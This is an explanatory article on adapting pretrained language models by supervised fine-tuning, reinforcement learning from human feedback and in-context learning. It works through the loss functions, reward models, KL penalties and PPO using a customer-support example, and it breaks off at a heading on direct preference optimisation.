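# Fine-tuning, human feedback and in-context learning as ways of adapting pretrained language models

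## What does it mean to adapt a pretrained language model?

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. Developers make one by *pretraining* a neural network on a very large collection of text, adjusting it until it predicts well what comes next. The result is a *base model*, which can produce grammatical prose, reproduce many facts and imitate most styles of writing, but which nobody has yet fitted to a job such as answering customers. Fitting it to a job is called *adaptation*, and developers mainly do it in three ways. They can train the model further on worked examples (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), train it to produce answers that people rate highly (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF), or leave it unchanged and put examples into the text it reads (in-context learning, or ICL).

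### Tokens, weights and context

A model works on *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) uses GPT-2, an OpenAI model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given a text, the model returns the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Software then picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so a 100-token answer takes 100 runs.

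The *weights* are the stored numbers that determine how a model turns input into output. The GPT-2 version in that work had 774 million. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Pretraining sets the weights, and ordinary use does not change them.

The *context* is all the text a model reads before it produces the next token, including instructions, documents, earlier conversation, the question, and any part of the answer it has already produced. Every model has a context window, which is the maximum length of the context. GPT-3's was 2,048 tokens, or a few pages of English.

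A base model often fails to answer even easy questions. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book on training language models by reinforcement, gives the example of asking one for the capital of France. The model may reply with questions about the capitals of Germany and then Italy, because quiz questions in its training text usually appear next to other quiz questions. Fortune (2022) described the same behaviour in GPT-3, which might respond to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old by writing similar requests. Neither case shows that the model lacks the facts. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 to predict the next word of Internet text, and OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) points out that this is a different task from doing what a user wants.

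A user can easily get around this by writing a text whose most likely continuation is the answer, for instance by putting "Q" before the question and "A" after it. The model then answers, even though nothing inside it has changed. This already adapts the model in a small way, and some notation helps show what kind of adaptation it is.

### Two things one can change

Write $x$ for the context, $y$ for an answer and $w$ for the weights. The model is then a probability distribution $p(y \mid x; w)$: the probability of answer $y$, given context $x$, for a model with weights $w$. Since the model produces one token at a time, the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

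$$p(y \mid x; w) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} p(y_k \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{k-1}; w)$$

Suppose the model assigns "Paris" a probability of 0.6 after the question about France, and a full stop a probability of 0.9 after "Paris". The two-token answer "Paris." then has a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54.

Adapting the model means making good answers more probable, and a developer can change only two parts of the expression to do this. Training replaces the weights $w$, and prompting replaces $x$ with a different or longer context. (Sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is, also affect the output, but they carry no information about the task.) New weights apply to every context the model is given, while a longer prompt affects only the requests that include it.

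In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects prompts with example answers and adjusts the model's weights to make each example answer more probable, token by token. This was the most common approach when Brown and colleagues wrote in 2020, and it typically took thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples for each task. They credited it with strong benchmark results but objected that every new task needs a new dataset, and that a model fitted to a narrow set of examples may rely on accidental features of those examples and do badly elsewhere.

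RLHF also changes the weights, but it trains the model using judgements of the model's own answers. People compare several answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. Reinforcement learning then shifts the language model, called the *policy* in this setting, towards answers with high predicted scores. This is useful because people can often tell which of two answers is better even when they would struggle to write a good one or say exactly what makes it good.

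In-context learning changes the text given to the model but not the model's weights. The user writes a few *demonstrations*, which are examples of the task with their answers, and puts the new question after them. Brown and colleagues named the settings by the number of demonstrations: zero-shot for an instruction alone, one-shot for a single demonstration, and few-shot for as many as fit in the context, which for GPT-3 meant roughly 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a test of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. It is open to dispute whether this should be called "learning". The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that the demonstrations can be seen as activating knowledge the model acquired in pretraining.

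### Why the methods are usually stacked

These three methods are alternatives for some decisions, but RLHF usually starts from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set the pattern with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations that hired labellers had written, trained a reward model on the labellers' rankings, and then ran reinforcement learning starting from the fine-tuned model.

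Verma gives a reason for that order. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen attempts that the model actually makes, and if every attempt is equally bad, the identical scores don't show which ones to strengthen. In his own project, a model that was supposed to use a search engine wrote malformed queries, so every attempt failed the format check and the reward stayed flat. After a short round of fine-tuning on a few hundred well-formed examples, some attempts passed and others failed, so reinforcement learning could begin. The argument applies only partly to RLHF, because a program did the scoring in his project, while a reward model produces graded scores that are rarely all the same. Still, raters don't produce very useful data when they compare two continuations that both ignore the question.

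The order is a convention, and developers depart from it. Ziegler and colleagues, who had no demonstrations of their style tasks, gave GPT-2 some extra training on a corpus of books and went straight to human comparisons. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models, describes fine-tuning three of them after reinforcement learning. By Verma's account, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with two rounds of fine-tuning, each followed by reinforcement learning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that developers rarely run the RLHF pipeline just once in production, since they keep updating the preference data and the reward model.

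Anyone can still prompt a model with demonstrations after it has been through all of these stages. So a claim that prompting beats fine-tuning, or the reverse, means little unless one knows which model each method started from. Informative comparisons hold the base model or the examples fixed, and ideally both.

### One company, 500 examples

Suppose a company has 500 past customer questions, each with a good answer from its support staff, and wants an assistant that handles new ones. If a customer writes that a parcel arrived damaged, a base model given only that message might well continue with a second complaint.

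With in-context learning, the company puts past questions and answers in the prompt before the new message, and the model continues the pattern. The size of the context window limits how many examples fit. Assuming a question and its answer take about 200 tokens, GPT-3 had room for about nine pairs plus the new exchange. All 500 pairs would take 100,000 tokens, which was more than models could take in 2020 but is possible now. Verma covers the extension of context to a million tokens. The company can start immediately, and it can correct an outdated answer by editing the prompt.

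With supervised fine-tuning, the company trains the model on the 500 pairs until it is likely to answer questions like its customers' the way its staff would. After that, the examples no longer need to be in the prompt. Five hundred is well below the thousands that Brown and colleagues thought typical, and far below the roughly 13,000 training prompts used in InstructGPT's supervised fine-tuning stage. But the company's model only has to handle support mail, whereas InstructGPT had to handle any request. A few hundred examples were enough to teach Verma's search model the format of its task. It is much less clear whether 500 would also teach the judgement behind a good refund decision.

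RLHF is harder to apply because the company's records hold only one good answer per question, with nothing to compare it with. Google's current preference tuning service, for example, takes a prompt with two responses and a label for the preferred one, according to Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models*. The company could still use its 500 questions as prompts, generate several answers to each, preferably from the model it has just fine-tuned, and ask its staff to rank them.

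Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine answers per prompt. Ranking four answers gives 6 pairs and ranking nine gives 36, so 500 questions would give the company between 3,000 and 18,000 comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues needed 5,000 human comparisons, each a choice of the best of four texts, to teach GPT-2 a style, and they used 60,000 for summarising. The figure of 18,000 somewhat overstates how much data the company would have, because pairs from one ranking overlap heavily. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled such pairs together as if they were separate data points, their reward model overfitted.

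The company could also use an existing reward model. The open training recipe *Rufus-Air* (2026) used a publicly available one for its RLHF stage and took only the prompts from a public dataset, so it needed no new human labels. However, an existing reward model reflects general preferences about answers and contains nothing about this company's returns policy. *FLOORA* (2026), a specialist model for architectural design, took a more laborious approach. It fine-tuned on layouts that architects had edited, trained its own reward model, and then used reinforcement learning with both that model's scores and automated checks.

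Most companies today would start with an assistant that a laboratory has already fine-tuned and trained with reinforcement learning, rather than a base model, and use the 500 examples to adapt it further. They would still have to choose between putting the examples in the prompt and using them to update the weights.

### Measuring how far a model has moved

Adaptation shifts probability from some answers to others, and it helps to have a number for the size of the shift. The usual one is the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler). Call the original model $\rho$ and the adapted one $\pi$. For a given context,

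$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \rho) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

To calculate this number, we take the logarithm of the ratio of each possible answer's new probability to its old one, then average the results, weighting each answer by its new probability. The number is zero if the probabilities haven't changed and grows as the adapted model gives more probability to answers that were unlikely under the original.

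Suppose only two things can happen when the customer writes about the parcel: the model answers, or it continues with another complaint. The original model does each half the time. After adaptation it answers with probability 0.9. With natural logarithms, which give the result in units called nats,

$$0.9 \ln \frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln \frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.529 - 0.161 = 0.368$$

The divergence also depends on the original model. If that model had answered only one time in a hundred, reaching the same 0.9 would have meant a divergence of about 3.82 nats, ten times as much. The order of the two models also affects the result. Swapping them in the first case gives 0.51 nats, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

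For longer texts the divergence adds up over tokens. In one experiment Ziegler and colleagues let a small GPT-2 move 8 nats away from its starting point over continuations of 24 tokens. That averages a third of a nat per token, or roughly the shift in the parcel example repeated at every step. To limit the drift, they subtracted a penalty from the reward as the divergence grew, partly because a reward model is only reliable on text similar to what it was trained on. The definition doesn't depend on weights, so one can also compare a single model with and without demonstrations in its context, and a good prompt can move the distribution a long way.

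### From GPT-2 to the models of 2026

Researchers began developing RLHF in 2017 for simulated robots and Atari games. Ziegler and colleagues applied it to the language model GPT-2 in 2019, both for continuing a text in a given style and for summarising, and several of them published another paper on summarising in 2020. That same year, GPT-3's few-shot results showed that a large enough base model could sometimes match fine-tuned systems from a prompt alone. OpenAI then combined RLHF with GPT-3 in InstructGPT, which it made the default on its paid service in January 2022. OpenAI's labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI suggested that the training mostly "unlocks" abilities the model already had, since it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining.

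Laboratories now combine these methods, and many have added reinforcement learning with *verifiable rewards*, in which a program checks the result, for instance by running tests on code. For such tasks, Verma often leaves out human preferences. Large commercial models still use them, at least where the developer discloses its data. Google's (2026) July summary of Gemini's training data lists instruction-tuning, reinforcement-learning and human-preference data, as does Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*. Anthropic (2026) discloses less. In its October model reports on Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it says that each model went through "substantial post-training" to bring its behaviour in line with the values in Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how the model should behave, but does not list the methods.

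## How does fine-tuning on in-domain examples work?

Supervised fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further in the same way as pretraining, but on prompts with example answers. One pass through all the examples is an *epoch*, and training often runs for several epochs.

### The loss and one training step

The quantity that training reduces is the *cross-entropy loss*. For a prompt $x$ and an example answer $y$ of $n$ tokens, it is

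$$L(w) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \log p(y_k \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{k-1}; w)$$

We calculate the loss by taking the negative logarithm of each correct token's probability, given the prompt and the correct tokens before it, and averaging the results. The loss is zero when every correct token has a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as any of those probabilities approaches zero.

The model first computes a score, called a *logit*, for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing by the total, so that the results sum to one. The *gradient* of the loss is the list of rates at which the loss changes as each logit changes, and training moves the logits in the opposite direction. For cross-entropy, each token's entry in the gradient is its current probability, minus 1 for the correct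 token (derived in the thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, 2025).

Return to the company with 500 support answers. Suppose its model has begun a reply about the damaged parcel with "We can offer you a", and only three tokens can come next. The staff's answer has "refund", which the model gives a probability of 0.2. The gradient for "refund" is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, and for the other two tokens it is just their probability. A step of size 1 subtracts the gradient from the logits:

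| Next token | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| refund (correct) | 0.20 | +0.8 | 0.46 |
| replacement | 0.50 | −0.5 | 0.31 |
| voucher | 0.30 | −0.3 | 0.23 |

The last column is each old probability multiplied by $e$ to the power of the change in the token's logit, which gives 0.445, 0.303 and 0.222, then divided by the sum of these products, 0.971. The loss on this token falls from 1.61 to 0.78. A second step would raise the probability of "refund" only to about 0.66, because its logit would rise by 0.54 instead of 0.8. Training therefore has the most effect on tokens that the model still gets wrong.

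### Why one example changes other answers

Fine-tuning changes the logits for a prompt by adjusting the model's weights. The same weights produce the logits for every prompt, so each training step also shifts the model's answers to questions that were not in the example.

In a simplified model, the final layer multiplies a weight matrix $W$ by a vector $h$ of length 1 that represents the prompt, so the logits are $Wh$. A training step of size 1 on $W$ changes the logits for that prompt by the amounts in the table. It changes the logits for another prompt, with vector $h'$, by those amounts times the overlap $h \cdot h'$, which is 1 for identical vectors and 0 for unrelated ones.

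Another customer ordered the wrong size and should get a replacement. Before the step, the model gives "replacement" a probability of 0.45, "refund" 0.30 and "voucher" 0.25. If the overlap with the damaged-parcel question is 0.7, the step raises "refund" to 0.50 and lowers "replacement" to 0.30, so the wrong answer becomes the most likely. If the overlap is 0.1, "replacement" only falls to 0.43 and remains the most likely.

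This side effect is also why fine-tuning is useful, since the company wants 500 old answers to influence the answers to new questions. The overlap needs to be high only where the answers should agree. In a full network, every layer changes and the relevant similarity is between the gradients for two inputs, but the pattern is the same. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* shows this with a network that classifies handwritten digits. One training step on a picture of a 4 made the network more likely to label a 9 as a 4 and had almost no effect on how it labeled a 0.

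Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, extended this analysis to language models. They hypothesize that it may explain why a fine-tuned model sometimes mistakenly answers question A with phrases or facts from the training answer to question B.

### What the examples can contain

The company could train the model on its manuals and returns policy as plain documents, computing the loss on every token. This *continued pretraining* gives the model domain vocabulary and facts but no practice in replying to a customer. Training on question-answer pairs provides that practice. The loss then usually covers only the answer tokens, because the customer will supply the question.

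Fine-tuning can follow continued pretraining. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) wanted models to know facts about invented people and answer questions about them, so they continued pretraining the models on the facts and then fine-tuned them on questions and answers.

*Instruction tuning* trains a model on examples from many different tasks, each with a written instruction, so that it learns to follow instructions for tasks it wasn't trained on. The mix of tasks matters a great deal. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN, a public collection of tasks, and another on about a million from T0, a similar collection. They compared both with a third copy, fine-tuned on labellers' demonstrations for roughly 13,000 prompts. Labellers preferred the FLAN model's answers to the third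 model's only 30% of the time, and the T0 model's only 27%. The public collections consist largely of tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering, but these made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The comparison favoured the model trained on demonstrations, though, because its training prompts came from much the same source as the test prompts.

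### Full fine-tuning and low-rank adapters

*Full fine-tuning* updates every weight, so each customised version of GPT-3 is another 175 billion numbers to store. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, short for low-rank adaptation. They guessed that the change a task requires is much simpler than the weight matrix it applies to. LoRA leaves the original matrix $W_0$ alone and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

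$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the *rank* $r$ is a small number that the developer chooses. A square matrix in GPT-3, with $d = k = 12{,}288$, has about 151 million weights. With $r = 4$, the adapter has 4 × (12,288 + 12,288) = 98,304 weights, about one for every 1,500 in the original matrix.

With this rank, $A$ reduces the 12,288 numbers coming into the layer to four, and $B$ turns those four into a correction to the layer's output. The correction is therefore always a mixture of the same four patterns. $B$ starts as all zeros, so the model begins training with its original behaviour. After training, the developer can store the adapter separately or add $BA$ into $W_0$, which leaves the model as fast as before. Hu and colleagues' adapter for GPT-3 took up 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for the model.

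They found that LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning on their tasks. Later comparisons are less favourable to LoRA when there is more to learn. According to the literature review in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), Biderman and colleagues found in 2024 that adapters of rank 16 and 64 trailed full fine-tuning on Llama-2-7B. Rank 256 closed the gap for instruction tuning but not for continued pretraining. The same review reports that LoRA trails full fine-tuning by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points on tasks with more than 1,000 training examples, when both methods use the same training procedure.

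The choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning probably matters little for a small dataset. *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines, found that the two performed equally well on small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer*, an adapter learns more slowly when the data exceed its capacity, but it doesn't hit a hard limit. A dataset of 500 pairs is unlikely to exceed that capacity.

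A badly chosen *learning rate*, the size of each training step, can distort such comparisons. Lee, Ko and colleagues reviewed 64 studies of LoRA variants in *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) and found that 46 had used a single fixed learning rate. After tuning the rate separately for nine variants and for ordinary LoRA, they found that the best scores of all ten methods were within 1–2% of one another. Two methods can also score equally but change the model in different ways. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2025), Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues found that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structures.

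### What imitation leaves out

In the table, the step pushed "replacement" down more than "voucher", but only because "replacement" was more probable to begin with. The loss would be the same even if a voucher would infuriate the customer and a replacement would be nearly as good as a refund. An example answer shows the model one acceptable reply, and the loss counts every other reply as equally wrong.

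The fine-tuning loss is an average over the tokens in a reply, so it gives no extra weight to the ones that matter most. Suppose two fluent replies differ only in whether the customer has 30 or 90 days to return an item. Training on the correct reply raises the probability of every token the two share before the number, and the number itself counts for no more in the average than the word "days" after it. The loss also doesn't measure whether the examples themselves are correct. If half of the staff offered refunds for damaged parcels and half offered vouchers, the loss is lowest for a model that does each half the time, even if company policy allows only one.

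Ouyang and colleagues faced a related problem in deciding how long to fine-tune GPT-3. They trained for 16 epochs and tracked the *validation loss*, which is the loss on examples held out of training. By this measure the models were overfitting after one epoch, meaning that they fitted the training examples at the expense of new ones. But human ratings of their answers kept improving with more epochs, as did scores from a reward model. A likely reason is that validation loss measures the probability of one labeller's exact wording, whereas raters judge what the model writes. Ouyang and colleagues chose their final fine-tuned model by its reward-model score.

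Imitation also trains the model to continue a staff member's words, but in use the model has to continue its own, including any mistakes. If it has a 1% chance per token of producing something no staff member would have written, a 100-token answer has a 63% chance of containing at least one such token, and the model then has to continue from a context unlike its training examples. Many of these mistakes are harmless, but the examples don't show the model how to recover from the rest.

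Finally, the person who wrote an answer may have used information the model doesn't have. The staff member looked up the order before writing "it left our warehouse on Tuesday". A model trained to imitate that sentence without access to the order learns to make up a dispatch date.

### New facts and hallucination

Fine-tuning can teach a model new facts, but the model may lose some it already had. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) measured both effects, mainly on Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. They first asked the base model each factual question 20 times, with different demonstrations in the prompt. They counted a fact as known if the model always answered correctly and as unknown if it never did. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts and tested it on known facts held out of training.

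In the first epoch or two, the model learned the question-answer format, and its accuracy on the held-out facts reached 93%. Over the following epochs it learned about 95% of the unknown facts, while its accuracy on the held-out facts fell by about 15 points. This drop did not occur when Kaplan and colleagues trained on known facts alone, so it was caused by the unknown facts and not by fine-tuning itself.

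The drop depends largely on how much the new facts overlap with what the model already knows. Kaplan and colleagues taught the model the countries of invented places, some with names resembling real cities, such as "Bergadena", and others with random codes for names. With a million new facts, the city-like names lowered the model's score on real places by 39 points, while the codes lowered it by at most 4. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also shifts its answer about Milan towards Greece, for the same reason that the refund example altered the answer about the wrong size. The experiment also tested two other explanations, that the model learns to answer whether or not it knows because every training example contains an answer, and that it runs out of room for facts. Neither accounts for the difference, because both sets trained the model to answer every question and contained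 equally many facts.

Kaplan and colleagues count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model used to answer the question correctly. Their experiment therefore does not rule out the first explanation for other hallucinations. Learning always to answer could still cause a model to invent answers to questions it could never answer.

Dang and colleagues found that the distribution of the new facts matters too. They used invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a major. When all the training questions about one attribute were about people new to the model, its accuracy on that attribute for people it already knew fell by more than half, and its accuracy on unrelated real-world questions also fell. Even a small number of new facts did severe damage if the training set contained no known facts of the same type. Adding a few known facts towards the end of training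 substantially reduced the harm.

Kaplan and colleagues tested two other remedies. One was to update only the attention layers, the parts of the network that move information between tokens. This preserved the old facts, but the model learned just 1% of the new ones. The other was *self-distillation*, which adds a penalty when the model's output probabilities drift from those of a frozen earlier copy. It works on the same principle as the KL penalty that Ziegler and colleagues used with GPT-2. Self-distillation cut the loss of old facts from 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new ones. LoRA did not help much at any rank they tried.

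Training on ordinary instruction data did less damage. After 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset, accuracy on known facts was 7.4 points below its peak but only 2.6 points below where it started. These experiments used fairly small models, up to 8 billion parameters for Kaplan and colleagues and 32 billion for Dang and colleagues, so the figures may not carry over to the largest models.

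For the company, the risk is mostly in answers that depend on its own policies, which the base model has probably never seen. Even if the model learns a policy, it may fail on some questions about it, since models trained on a fact stated in one order often fail when a question reverses that order. The company can train on the 500 pairs for tone and format and put the current returns policy in the prompt, so that it can change the policy without retraining the model.

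## How does reinforcement learning from human feedback turn ratings into behaviour?

RLHF trains a model on comparisons between answers, whereas supervised fine-tuning trains it to imitate a single answer. Developers have since changed almost every part of the procedure OpenAI used to build InstructGPT in 2022, but it is easiest to understand the changes by starting with that version.

### Demonstrations and rankings

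Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, chosen partly for how often they ranked answers the same way the researchers did. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3 on the contractors' demonstrations for 16 epochs as a baseline, but trained the copy meant for reinforcement learning for only 2. They also mixed some pretraining text into the second copy's fine-tuning, because this helped the reinforcement learning that followed.

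The contractors then gave each of the four to nine answers to a prompt a quality score from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. After that they ranked the answers, and the reward model learned from the rankings.

OpenAI's instructions to contractors also shaped the result. While they were producing training data, it asked them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, it asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. So the reward model learned different priorities from the ones OpenAI used to judge the finished model.

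### Turning rankings into a score

The reward model takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single number, $r(x, y)$. Ouyang and colleagues made theirs from a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 by replacing the last layer, which normally produces token probabilities, with one that outputs this number. They used this model to train policies of every size because a 175-billion-parameter reward model was unstable in training.

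A ranking doesn't contain target scores, so the developer needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual rule is the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the probability that a person prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ depends only on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

When two answers have equal rewards, the model predicts that people will split evenly between them. When the rewards differ by 1, it predicts that 73% of people will prefer the higher-scoring answer, since $1/(1 + e^{-1}) \approx 0.731$. The predicted share rises to 88% for a gap of 2 and 95% for a gap of 3.

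Training then adjusts the reward model's weights to make the contractors' actual choices probable. For a pair in which the contractor preferred $y_w$ (the winner) to $y_l$ (the loser), the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose the reward model gives 1 to a support reply that offers a refund and 0 to one that offers a voucher. The loss is 0.31 if the contractor preferred the refund and 1.31 if the contractor preferred the voucher, and in the second case training corrects the scores almost three times as strongly. Ouyang and colleagues averaged this loss over all the pairs in a ranking and kept those pairs together in one update, which stopped the overfitting that shuffling the pairs had caused.

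The loss depends only on the gaps between scores, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt would change nothing. Because the scores have no natural zero, Ouyang and colleagues shifted them so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged 0. A gap measures how consistently people prefer one answer to another, which isn't the same as how much better it is. If nine raters in ten prefer a reply for its friendlier greeting, the gap that fits their choices is $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$. The gap would be the same if nine in ten preferred it because the other reply misstated the returns policy.

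### How reliable the ratings are

Ouyang and colleagues found that two contractors agreed on which of two answers was better 72.6% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. To test whether a reward model could predict the choices of people it hadn't learned from, they split the contractors into five groups, trained the model on data from four and tested it on the fifth. It predicted the held-out group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the contractors whose data it had trained on.

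The reward model predicts a new contractor's choice nearly as well as another contractor's choice would. This suggests that it learned preferences the contractors share, not just individual quirks. The result is weaker evidence about people in general, because the contractors were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia.

Even a perfect reward model would predict raters' choices with well under 100% accuracy. If raters are interchangeable and any two agree 73% of the time, the best possible accuracy in predicting one rater's choice is between 73% and 84%. It is 73% if raters are unanimous on some comparisons and evenly split on the rest, and 84% if every comparison has the same 84-to-16 majority. In the second case, about one label in six goes against the majority, and OpenAI usually had only one contractor label each comparison.

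Random disagreement among raters mostly averages out over a large dataset, but a taste they share doesn't, because the reward model can't distinguish it from quality. InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was because they had told contractors to reward answers that admitted uncertainty.

### The objective and its optimum

The policy is now to produce answers with high rewards. As in Ziegler and colleagues' work with GPT-2, the standard objective subtracts a penalty for drift, which keeps the policy near the kind of text that the reward model can judge. Write $\rho$ for the *reference model*, which is the fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning, and $\pi$ for the policy. For each prompt, training tries to maximise

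$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \rho)$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. The second is the KL divergence from the reference model, multiplied by a number $\beta$ that the developer chooses.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, build on a known result about this objective: we can write down the best possible policy exactly. It is

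$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In words, take each answer's probability under the reference model, multiply it by $e$ to the power of its reward divided by $\beta$, and then divide by the total, $Z(x)$, so that the probabilities sum to one. To see why this is the optimum, note that both terms of $J$ are averages over the policy's answers, so they combine into the average of $r - \beta \log(\pi/\rho)$. Rewriting $r$ in terms of $\pi^*$ turns this into

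$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so $J$ is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$.

Return to the customer with the damaged parcel. Suppose the reference model offers a refund with probability 0.2, a replacement with 0.5 and a voucher with 0.3, and that the refund reply has a reward of 1 while the other two have 0. The optimal policy depends heavily on $\beta$:

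| Reply | Reference model | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| refund (reward 1) | 20% | 40% | 65% | 99.98% |
| replacement (reward 0) | 50% | 37% | 22% | 0.01% |
| voucher (reward 0) | 30% | 22% | 13% | 0.01% |

For $\beta = 0.5$, the refund's weight is $0.2 \times e^{2} \approx 1.48$, and the other two keep their weights of 0.5 and 0.3. The refund's share of the total is 1.48/2.28, or 65%. For $\beta = 0.1$, the multiplier is $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and the other replies' combined share is almost zero.

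The optimum at $\beta = 0.5$ still offers the worse replies about a third of the time because of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. A policy that always offered a refund would be 1.61 nats away from that model, so its score would be 1 − 0.5 × 1.61 ≈ 0.20. That is slightly less than the unchanged model would score, while the 65% policy scores 0.41.

The formula also shows what RLHF does when raters disagree. A reward gap of 1 between two answers means that 27% of raters prefer the lower-scoring one. If the reference model gives both answers equal probability, the optimal policy at $\beta = 1$ reproduces the raters' 73-to-27 split, but at $\beta = 0.1$ it almost always gives the majority's choice. RLHF with a small $\beta$ therefore turns even a modest majority into a near-certainty, whereas supervised fine-tuning reproduces the mix in its examples. Favouring the majority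 this strongly helps when the minority rated carelessly, but it is a drawback when customers want different things.

Finally, the optimum multiplies the reference model's probabilities, so an answer that model almost never gives will usually stay rare. With a reward advantage of 1 and $\beta = 0.5$, an answer with a one-in-a-million chance rises to at most about seven in a million. This is another reason to fine-tune on demonstrations first.

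### How PPO updates the policy

Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly for real text, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. Training has to approach $\pi^*$ by trying out answers. Ouyang and colleagues did this with *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), an algorithm OpenAI had published in 2017. One round of their training worked roughly as follows.

1. The policy writes an answer to each of 512 prompts, and the software records how probable each token was at the time.
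2. The reward model scores each finished answer. At every token, the software also subtracts $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference model's, which is how the KL penalty enters.
3. Another network, the *value model*, estimates how much reward to expect from each point in the answer. The *advantage* of a token measures how much better things turned out than that estimate. A score of 1.5 counts as a disappointment on a prompt where the policy normally gets 2.
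4. The software adjusts the policy's weights to make tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the advantage.
5. It throws the answers away, and the updated policy writes new ones.

In step 4, PPO limits how far one round can move the policy. Let $u$ be a token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability when the policy wrote it, and let $A$ be its advantage. PPO maximises

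$$\min\big(u A,\ \mathrm{clip}(u,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big)$$

where "clip" replaces any value outside the range with the nearest end of it. Ouyang and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.2. If a token had a probability of 0.20 and a positive advantage, the expression stops increasing once the probability reaches 0.24, so that token no longer pushes the weights. With a negative advantage, the push stops at 0.16. The probability can still go past these points, because updates for other tokens change the same weights.

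Clipping and the KL penalty both restrain the policy. Clipping compares it with the version that generated the current batch, so the policy can still move far from its starting point over many small updates. The KL penalty always compares it with the fixed reference model. Ouyang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.02, so one extra unit of reward offset 50 nats of divergence over a whole answer. This is a weak penalty, and the length of training probably limited the drift as well.

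The KL penalty also failed to preserve some of GPT-3's existing skills. After PPO, the models did worse on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation. In experiments with the 1.3-billion-parameter model, Ouyang and colleagues raised $\beta$ to 100 times its default, but this reduced the reward sharply without recovering the lost performance. Mixing updates on ordinary pretraining text into the PPO updates worked better, and OpenAI used this method for the models it called InstructGPT. The penalty probably fell short because it only measures drift on answers to customers' prompts, which rarely exercise those skills.

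### Direct preference optimisation

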